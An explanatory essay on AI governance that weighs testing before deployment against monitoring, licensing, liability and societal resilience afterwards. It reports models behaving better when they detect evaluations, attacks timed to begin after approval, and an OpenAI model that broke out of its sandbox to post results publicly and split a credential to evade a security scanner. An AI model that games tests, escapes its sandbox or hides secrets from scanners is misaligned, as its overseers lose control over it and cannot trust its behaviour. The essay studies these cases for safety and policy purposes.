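A chatbot could pass the hospital's 300-case test and still be fairly dangerous. One that gave a dangerous dose once in 200 answers would have a 22 per cent chance of passing (0.995^300). If the pharmacists asked it 100 questions a day, it would suggest about 180 dangerous doses a year, all of which they would have to catch.

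Stricter limits quickly require more trials than evaluators can run. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculates the number needed for a robot test in which an unwanted event normally happens in 45 per cent of trials. An evaluator would need about 23,000 trials to rule out a rate just one percentage point higher, but the experiment was limited to 40.

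Language models can also often detect when they are being evaluated, according to Needham and colleagues (2025), cited by Singh. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will look safer than it is. Knecht and colleagues (2026), also cited by Singh, found that this awareness has a limited effect on behaviour, so it is a reason to discount good results somewhat, but not to ignore them. Tests built from real past cases are probably harder to recognise than invented ones.

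A model's abilities grow when users add tools or information, as happened with the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. A developer may test a chatbot alone and find it harmless, but a customer may later connect it to a search engine and a laboratory's ordering system, a combination nobody has tested.

Some harms appear only when many people use a system. Suppose the chatbot recommends broad-spectrum antibiotics, which kill many kinds of bacteria, slightly more often than pharmacists would. In a four-week trial, this might mean eight extra prescriptions in 400, too few to distinguish from chance, and they might not harm any patient. If thousands of hospitals made the same small change for years, resistant bacteria could become more common. A larger trial would not help much, because the harm comes from the combined effect of prescriptions across many hospitals and takes years to develop.

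### An adversary that waits for approval

Someone can also defeat a test by behaving well until it is over. Carmakers have done this with software that reduced a car's emissions only during official tests. Singh, a researcher at Fujitsu, proved in October 2026 how much risk such an adversary can leave after the test.

In the hospital's case, the adversary might be an outsider who can alter the drug database that the chatbot reads. This person changes nothing until the hospital approves the chatbot, then starts altering doses. During the tests and the trial, the pharmacists see exactly what they would see without an adversary, so no analysis of the results could reveal the danger.

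The expected number of extra dangerous answers is at least H × (v − p) × (1 − γ). H is the number of answers that nobody checks after approval, v is the rate of dangerous answers under attack, p is the ordinary rate, and 1 − γ is the minimum chance of approval the hospital wants for a sound chatbot. If H is 10,000, v is 10 per cent, p is 1 per cent and 1 − γ is 95 per cent, the adversary can cause at least 855 extra dangerous answers on average (10,000 × 0.09 × 0.95).

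The formula does not include the test's length or difficulty, so a test ten times as long leaves the number at 855 if a sound chatbot still passes as often. The hospital could reduce the number to zero by approving no chatbots, but then it would have none to use.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The adversary can tell when the hospital has approved the chatbot.
- The approval is permanent, and nobody acts on later results.
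- A waiting adversary leaves no trace at all in what the evaluators see.
- The adversary still has access after approval.

If any of these is false, the proof no longer guarantees the adversary that much success. The result also doesn't show that such adversaries are common. Ordinary faults, like the wrong doses for children under two, also occur before approval, so testing remains a good way to find them.

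Singh's experiments show that the attack is feasible in simulations. In one, a language model directed a team of robots, and an attack that began after approval brought the robots too close to each other in 34 of 36 episodes. The approval test was deliberately weak, requiring only three clean episodes, so the result illustrates the mechanism but provides little evidence about stricter tests. In a better-controlled banking experiment, Singh took 48 runs in which an AI agent had passed its assessment and continued each one twice, once with an attack and once without. The agent broke a security rule in 96 of 192 tasks under attack and in none of the 191 completed tasks without one.

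The adversary may not need to know the date of approval. In another experiment, Singh had a language model play the attacker and gave it only unreliable hints about whether the assessment was over. On average, the model put the probability that the assessment had ended at 7 per cent during the assessment and 74 per cent afterwards. With meaningless hints, the figures were 14 and 49 per cent. The unreliable but informative hints also seemed to increase violations, from 1.41 to 2.07 per run, but that increase could disappear if the incomplete runs were counted in the least favourable way.

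The most effective change was to keep monitoring after approval and make the approval revocable. Singh had a monitor count violations over 24 banking tasks and stop the agent permanently when there were too many. Violations fell from 12 to 3.81 per run, even though the attacker knew the monitor's rule and could see its current reading. The monitor raised no false alarms in 48 runs without an attack. But stopping the agent also cut the average number of tasks it carried out from 24 to about 12, so violations per task fell less sharply, from 0.50 to 0.31. The monitor also needs trustworthy reports of what went wrong, which a hospital has only if someone checks the doses.

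## How should effort be divided between controls before and after deployment?

A pharmacist who spends 100 hours testing a chatbot before the hospital adopts it cannot spend those hours checking its answers afterwards. Developers and regulators face the same trade-off with larger budgets. The best division depends mainly on how much harm a fault can do before anyone stops it and on how many copies of the system a correction can reach.

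### The argument for earlier control

The argument for doing more before deployment has four premises:

1. Some of the harms that AI systems can cause are severe.
2. Some controls after deployment come too late or miss some of the copies.
3. Controls before deployment reduce those harms.
4. They cost less than the losses they prevent.

The first two premises are hard to deny because they cover only some systems, but people disagree about which ones. A wrong antibiotic dose can kill a child, unlike a clumsy sentence in a letter. Controls after deployment work well on a hosted model whose fault users notice at once, and badly on published weights. The third premise depends on whether a test can find the fault and whether people could get the same dangerous help from a model that is already public. The fourth depends on what people lose while they wait.

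All four premises have to hold for the same system. An argument for early control can be persuasive but still faulty if it combines the severity of harm from a model that could help someone make a pathogen, the irreversibility of releasing an open-weight model and the low cost of testing a chatbot for a week. Opponents of early control make the reverse mistake when they assume that a model anyone can download can be corrected as quickly as a hosted chatbot.

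### A simple formula for the loss

A short formula shows how much the second premise matters. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that a fault does the same amount of harm, h, every day. People take T days to detect it and send out a correction, which never reaches a share u of the copies. Those copies stay in use until day H. The total loss is:

h × [T + u × (H − T)]

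Every copy does harm for the first T days, and the unreachable ones continue for the remaining H − T days.

If T is 15 days and H is 1,000 days, the loss is 15h for a hosted model, where the correction reaches every copy. For an open-weight model, where the correction misses 90 per cent of copies, the loss is 901.5h (15 + 0.9 × 985), about 60 times as much.

Suppose a new model has a 5 per cent chance of such a fault, and that a test before release would catch 40 per cent of faults. The test has a 2 per cent chance (0.05 × 0.4) of preventing the whole loss. The developer could instead spend the money on monitoring that halves T to 7.5 days.

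| | Hosted model, every copy within reach | Open-weight model, 90% out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the fault exists | 15h | 901.5h |
| Average value of the test | 0.3h | 18h |
| Average value of halving T | 0.375h | 0.0375h |

If the harm is $10,000 a day, the test is worth about $180,000 for the open-weight model but only $3,000 for the hosted one. Better monitoring is worth only $375 for the open-weight model but $3,750 for the hosted one, slightly more than the test.

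On these numbers, the test becomes the better use of effort once u reaches only about four copies in 1,000, because each copy out of reach keeps doing harm for almost three years. A company that hosts its model for most customers but gives copies to a few should not plan as if it could correct every copy.

An incomplete correction, like Waymo's update for school buses, has the same effect as unreachable copies. If a correction reaches every copy of a hosted model but removes only half the harm, and nobody improves on it, the loss is 507.5h instead of 15h.

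### What the formula leaves out

The formula spreads harm evenly over time, but some harm is sudden. If an attacker uses a model to shut down a power grid in one afternoon, most of the damage is done before anyone can act, even if the model is hosted. Halving T would prevent very little of it, while the test would still have a 2 per cent chance of preventing the whole loss.

Other harm grows over time. If the daily harm doubles every five days, the total over 15 days is about 47 times the first day's harm. Stopping it after 10 days would cut the total to about 20 times that first day's harm, so for a hosted model, responding slightly faster could be worth a great deal. Harm can also fade as people move to newer models. If the number of faulty copies of the open-weight model in use halved every 100 days, the loss would be about 130h instead of 901.5h, and the test would be worth 2.6h instead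 of 18h, which is still about nine times its value for a hosted model.

The formula also leaves out what people lose when a test delays a useful product. Suppose the test takes ten days and the product would have given people a benefit of b per day. The delay is then worthwhile for the hosted model only if b is less than about 3 per cent of h, whereas for the open-weight model b could be as high as 1.8 times h. These figures are a strong argument against making every hosted product wait for a long test.

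The 40 per cent figure is far too optimistic for faults that appear only in use. More hours on OpenAI's existing tests, for example, would probably not have caught GPT-4o's flattery. A small first release with close monitoring is a better way to look for such faults.

### The value of waiting

Economists have studied similar choices for half a century. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a wild area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it in future. A society that waits can still develop the land later, but it cannot restore the wilderness after development. If better information is coming, waiting therefore has extra value, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible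 decision.

Publishing a model's weights is a similar decision. Suppose publication brings a benefit of 100 if the model is safe and a loss of 300 if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 20 per cent. Publishing now is worth 20 on average (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300), which is better than never publishing. Now suppose six months of research would settle whether the model is dangerous but reduce the benefit by a tenth. The developer would then publish only a safe model, and waiting would be worth 72 on average (0.8 × 90).

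Waiting loses its advantage if the developer can reverse its decision with little loss. For a developer that hosted the model and could withdraw it after a loss of only 5 if it proved dangerous, immediate release would be worth 79 (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 5). Waiting also has no advantage if nobody learns anything in the meantime. The developer would face the same risk six months later with a smaller benefit, and publication would be worth 12 instead of 20.

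But delay can also cause irreversible losses. A patient who dies while officials study a diagnostic tool cannot benefit from its later approval. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy may be as irreversible as the losses it is meant to prevent. In the earlier example, waiting remains the better choice until delay destroys three-quarters of the benefit. A six-month delay would rarely destroy that much of the benefit of a general chatbot, but it might for a model that finds software flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

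Developers often have an option between full release and no release. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value change when people can develop part of an area instead of only all or none of it. Releasing a hosted model in stages is a similar partial option. It is especially useful for AI because much of the information a developer needs comes only from people using the system, so waiting alone would not provide it.

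### Licensing or approval before release

Licensing would put much of the effort before release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) described two kinds of licence. A deployment licence would require a developer to show that it met safety standards before releasing an advanced model widely. A development licence would apply earlier, because someone could steal or leak a model before its release. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing might be an excessive burden for the systems of 2023 but could become justified if models began to pose severe risks to the public. *Frontier AI Regulation: Safeguards Amid Rapid Progress* (Anderljung and Korinek, January 2024) called for strong oversight, transparent reporting and effective risk management of the most advanced systems.

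Licensing had powerful supporters from the start. *Certified Safe* (2024) quotes testimony in favour of it from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley also included it in a proposed framework.

Dario Amodei is now among the most prominent advocates of government control over the release of advanced AI models, although he used to prefer laws that only required companies to disclose their safety tests and incidents. He explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 the risks were too unclear for anyone to write good rules. He accepts Collingridge's dilemma and the objection, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information they need. But he thinks the risks are now clear enough, and compares advanced models to aeroplanes. Under his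 proposal, outside experts would test each model for dangers in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

Parts of this proposal have reached Congress. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that three senators were negotiating a bill in September 2026 to let the government block certain unsafe models. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. An article in Just Security goes further and suggests that governments license large training runs and enforce the rule through the small number of chip makers and cloud companies.

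#### Queues, competition and favouritism

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, calls such an agency "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports three of his objections: models would wait in long queues, the United States would fall behind China, and Anthropic would benefit from rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Amodei replied that many of the rules he supports exempt smaller companies or less capable models. Kahn adds that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, but this only partly answers the objection about China, because labelling rules don't delay releases. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, also warn that overly strict rules may push development into countries with less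 oversight.

The queues are a practical problem that money could solve. Suppose an agency can test four models a month and companies submit six. After a year, 24 models are waiting, and the next one will wait six months. A deadline for testing would end the queue, but about a third of the models would be released untested. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal with such a deadline. Under the proposal, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would test models but could not block them. The paper concludes that the testing requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staffing and tools.

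Favouritism is harder to prevent. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that officials could use approval to punish companies they dislike. Recent events in the United States make this fear reasonable. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*). Ten days after the order, the government used export controls against Fable 5.

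The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the review is now voluntary in name only. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, agrees, and complains in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. The White House finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

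Supporters of licensing can reply that these are faults of a secret system with no fixed standards. Amodei's plan would limit the government's power to the four dangers. Published tests and a right of appeal would make abuse easier to prove, though courts are slow. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) therefore favors keeping CAISI as a technical partner that works with and learns from companies. This avoids giving officials a veto but leaves the decision to release with the company that profits from it.

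### Learning through gradual deployment

OpenAI initially withheld its early model GPT-2 because it feared malicious use. It has since adopted what it calls iterative deployment, releasing a series of steadily more capable systems and learning from each. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because people learn how to make the next system safe by using the current one, and because gradual release gives society time to adapt.

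Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected when the company published this account, arguing that it subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The approach also depends on capabilities increasing in small steps, because experience with one model is a poor guide to a far more capable one. The people harmed while the company learns may also never have agreed to take part.

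OpenAI says it does not have to release everything to everyone. It may limit a risky model to trusted users or a controlled environment, or share a technology the model has developed rather than the model itself. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI's latest defence of this approach, describes a model that only some of its staff could use.

OpenAI had built the model to work alone for long periods. In one task, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results publicly on GitHub. In another, it split an access credential into two pieces so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured such behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that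 reviews a whole session and can pause it. In a small set of replayed tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The company then restored limited access.

This is good evidence that limited use reveals faults that tests miss. But even limited use can have irreversible effects. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, which described a faster way to train a small language model, but others had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cite it. The method was harmless, but OpenAI could not have taken back a dangerous one either.

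OpenAI published the account on 20 July 2026, the same day it linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. Whatever the company had learned from its staff's use of one model had not prevented a much more serious failure elsewhere in its research.

### Freedom to innovate, with liability afterwards

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the libertarian R Street Institute, has long argued for what he calls permissionless innovation, the idea that people should be able to create new technology without asking for approval. In R Street's *Weekend Interview*, he contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which he calls a "mother, may I" approach. According to R Street's *The high price of regulating AI*, he makes an exception for concrete, near-term threats and wants targeted laws against specific abuses. Most control would therefore come after deployment, through courts and existing law.

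Option value can also be an argument for delaying regulation. Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, recommended that Congress hold off new AI rules for a time. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ball worried that early attempts to control AI could lock society into a bad path. Rules can become entrenched because agencies and compliance departments have an interest in keeping them. But Congress can repeal a law or give it an expiry date, while nobody can recall published weights, so the case for waiting is stronger for releasing weights than for passing laws.

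The main weakness of liability is that it works only if the victim can prove what caused the harm and the defendant can pay. If a company worth $1 billion causes $50 billion in damage, it can pay at most 2 per cent, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it far too little reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance would help with payment, as it does for drivers, but it would not help victims prove what caused the harm or identify the company responsible.

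Thierer's exception for concrete threats is a partial reply, and it may now cover more than when he first made it. After the Hugging Face break-in, the danger from models that are good at hacking is hardly speculative. His case is much stronger for ordinary products. He told a House committee in 2025 that paperwork favours companies with the resources to deal with it. A start-up selling a letter-writing tool should not need the same approval as the developer of a new model for cyberattacks.

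His latest writing mainly criticises stricter proposals. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), which he wrote with Nicholas Thielman, attacks a bill with prison sentences of up to 20 years and an indefinite pause on AI development. He also shares the Cato Institute's fear of favouritism. After the government moved against Fable 5, he warned about the treatment of "politically unfavored actors" in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). His side still has considerable influence. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, November 2026) pointed out that any bill from the new Congress would have to survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation.

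### Building society's capacity to cope

Hospitals, banks and governments can also reduce the harm a dangerous model does, even if nobody can control the model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) describes this as a repeated cycle. People identify and assess a risk, work out possible responses, carry out the best ones, and measure whether they worked. A society is resilient if it can keep repeating this cycle.

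For example, a hospital might learn that criminals are using AI to write convincing emails that steal passwords. It could compare staff training with physical login keys, choose the keys, and count how many accounts criminals still enter. In the formula, the keys lower h for every model, including stolen models and those whose makers nobody can identify.

Speed is the main difficulty. Bernardi and colleagues accept that the pace of AI, the possible scale of its effects and the indirect way some harms arise make the cycle unusually hard to carry out. Suppose a hosted model becomes able to find a certain kind of software flaw, an open-weight model can do the same six months later, and hospitals need a year to replace their vulnerable software. Even if the hospitals start at once and manage the work well, they are exposed for six months. For some dangers, such as a new pathogen, an adequate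 defence might take much longer.

Earlier controls can close part of this gap by giving people more time to adapt. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, quoted in Just Security, argues that restrictions on chip exports will not work forever but can allow time for other measures. Anthropic similarly released Mythos 5 to selected defenders so that they could repair software before attackers had an equally capable model. With six months' warning of this kind, the hospitals in the example could finish in time.

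It is still hard to know how well prepared a society is. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) builds on Bernardi and colleagues' work and proposes ways to measure preparedness. Such measurements could help governments decide when a release is safe, because the same model is less dangerous where hospitals have offline backups and laboratories screen orders for DNA. But a developer that publishes a model's weights makes them available everywhere, including in countries with few defences.

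### Which systems need strict control before deployment

The four positions conflict less than their advocates suggest, because each suits some systems better than others. Strict early control makes sense if a single incident could be disastrous, or if serious harm would continue because nobody could correct the system. Later correction is enough if the harm is small, people notice it quickly, and a correction reaches every copy of the system. The table applies this reasoning to typical cases.

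| System | How it could do harm | Work before deployment | Work after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chatbot that drafts letters | Small mistakes that users can usually see | A short test | Most of the effort: user reports, updates and rollbacks |
| Hosted chatbot that suggests drug doses | Errors that are easy to miss and can kill a patient | A test on the hospital's own cases, then a limited trial | Independent dose checks and regular tests |
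| Agent that sends payments or deletes files | Rapid damage before anyone notices | Spending limits, delays and backups | Alarms, and someone on duty who can stop it |
| Hosted model with dangerous new abilities in hacking or biology | A sudden attack, or information that nobody can take back | Strict outside testing, with a power to block release; access for defenders first | Account checks, filters and rapid withdrawal |
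| Open-weight model that adds little to existing dangers | Minor faults that remain in copies for years | Most of the developer's effort, but no long delay | Corrected versions for those who want them |
| Open-weight model with dangerous new abilities | Severe harm from copies that nobody can recall | The strictest testing, including after harmful retraining; hosted access before any decision to publish | Mainly defences at the likely targets |

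Strict control does not always require a government licence. A hospital can test a dosing chatbot itself and refuse to buy it if it fails, and a company can set its own agent's spending limit. The case for official approval is strongest for models with dangerous new abilities, because their victims may have no connection with the developer or its customers. A power company hacked using such a model could not have protected itself by negotiating a safer contract or choosing another model.

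Nobody knows for certain which row a new model belongs in until someone tests it. It would be sensible to test every advanced model fairly quickly for a few dangerous abilities, and to run longer, more expensive tests only on models that show signs of them. Most products built on the tested models would not need to wait for the government. The quick test would sometimes miss a dangerous model, so it should be stricter for a developer that plans to publish the weights than for one that can still withdraw the model.

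A system can also move to a different row after people have adopted it. If the hospital lets its dosing chatbot enter prescriptions directly, the chatbot becomes an agent. The hospital should treat that change as a new deployment and test the limits and alarms before granting access.
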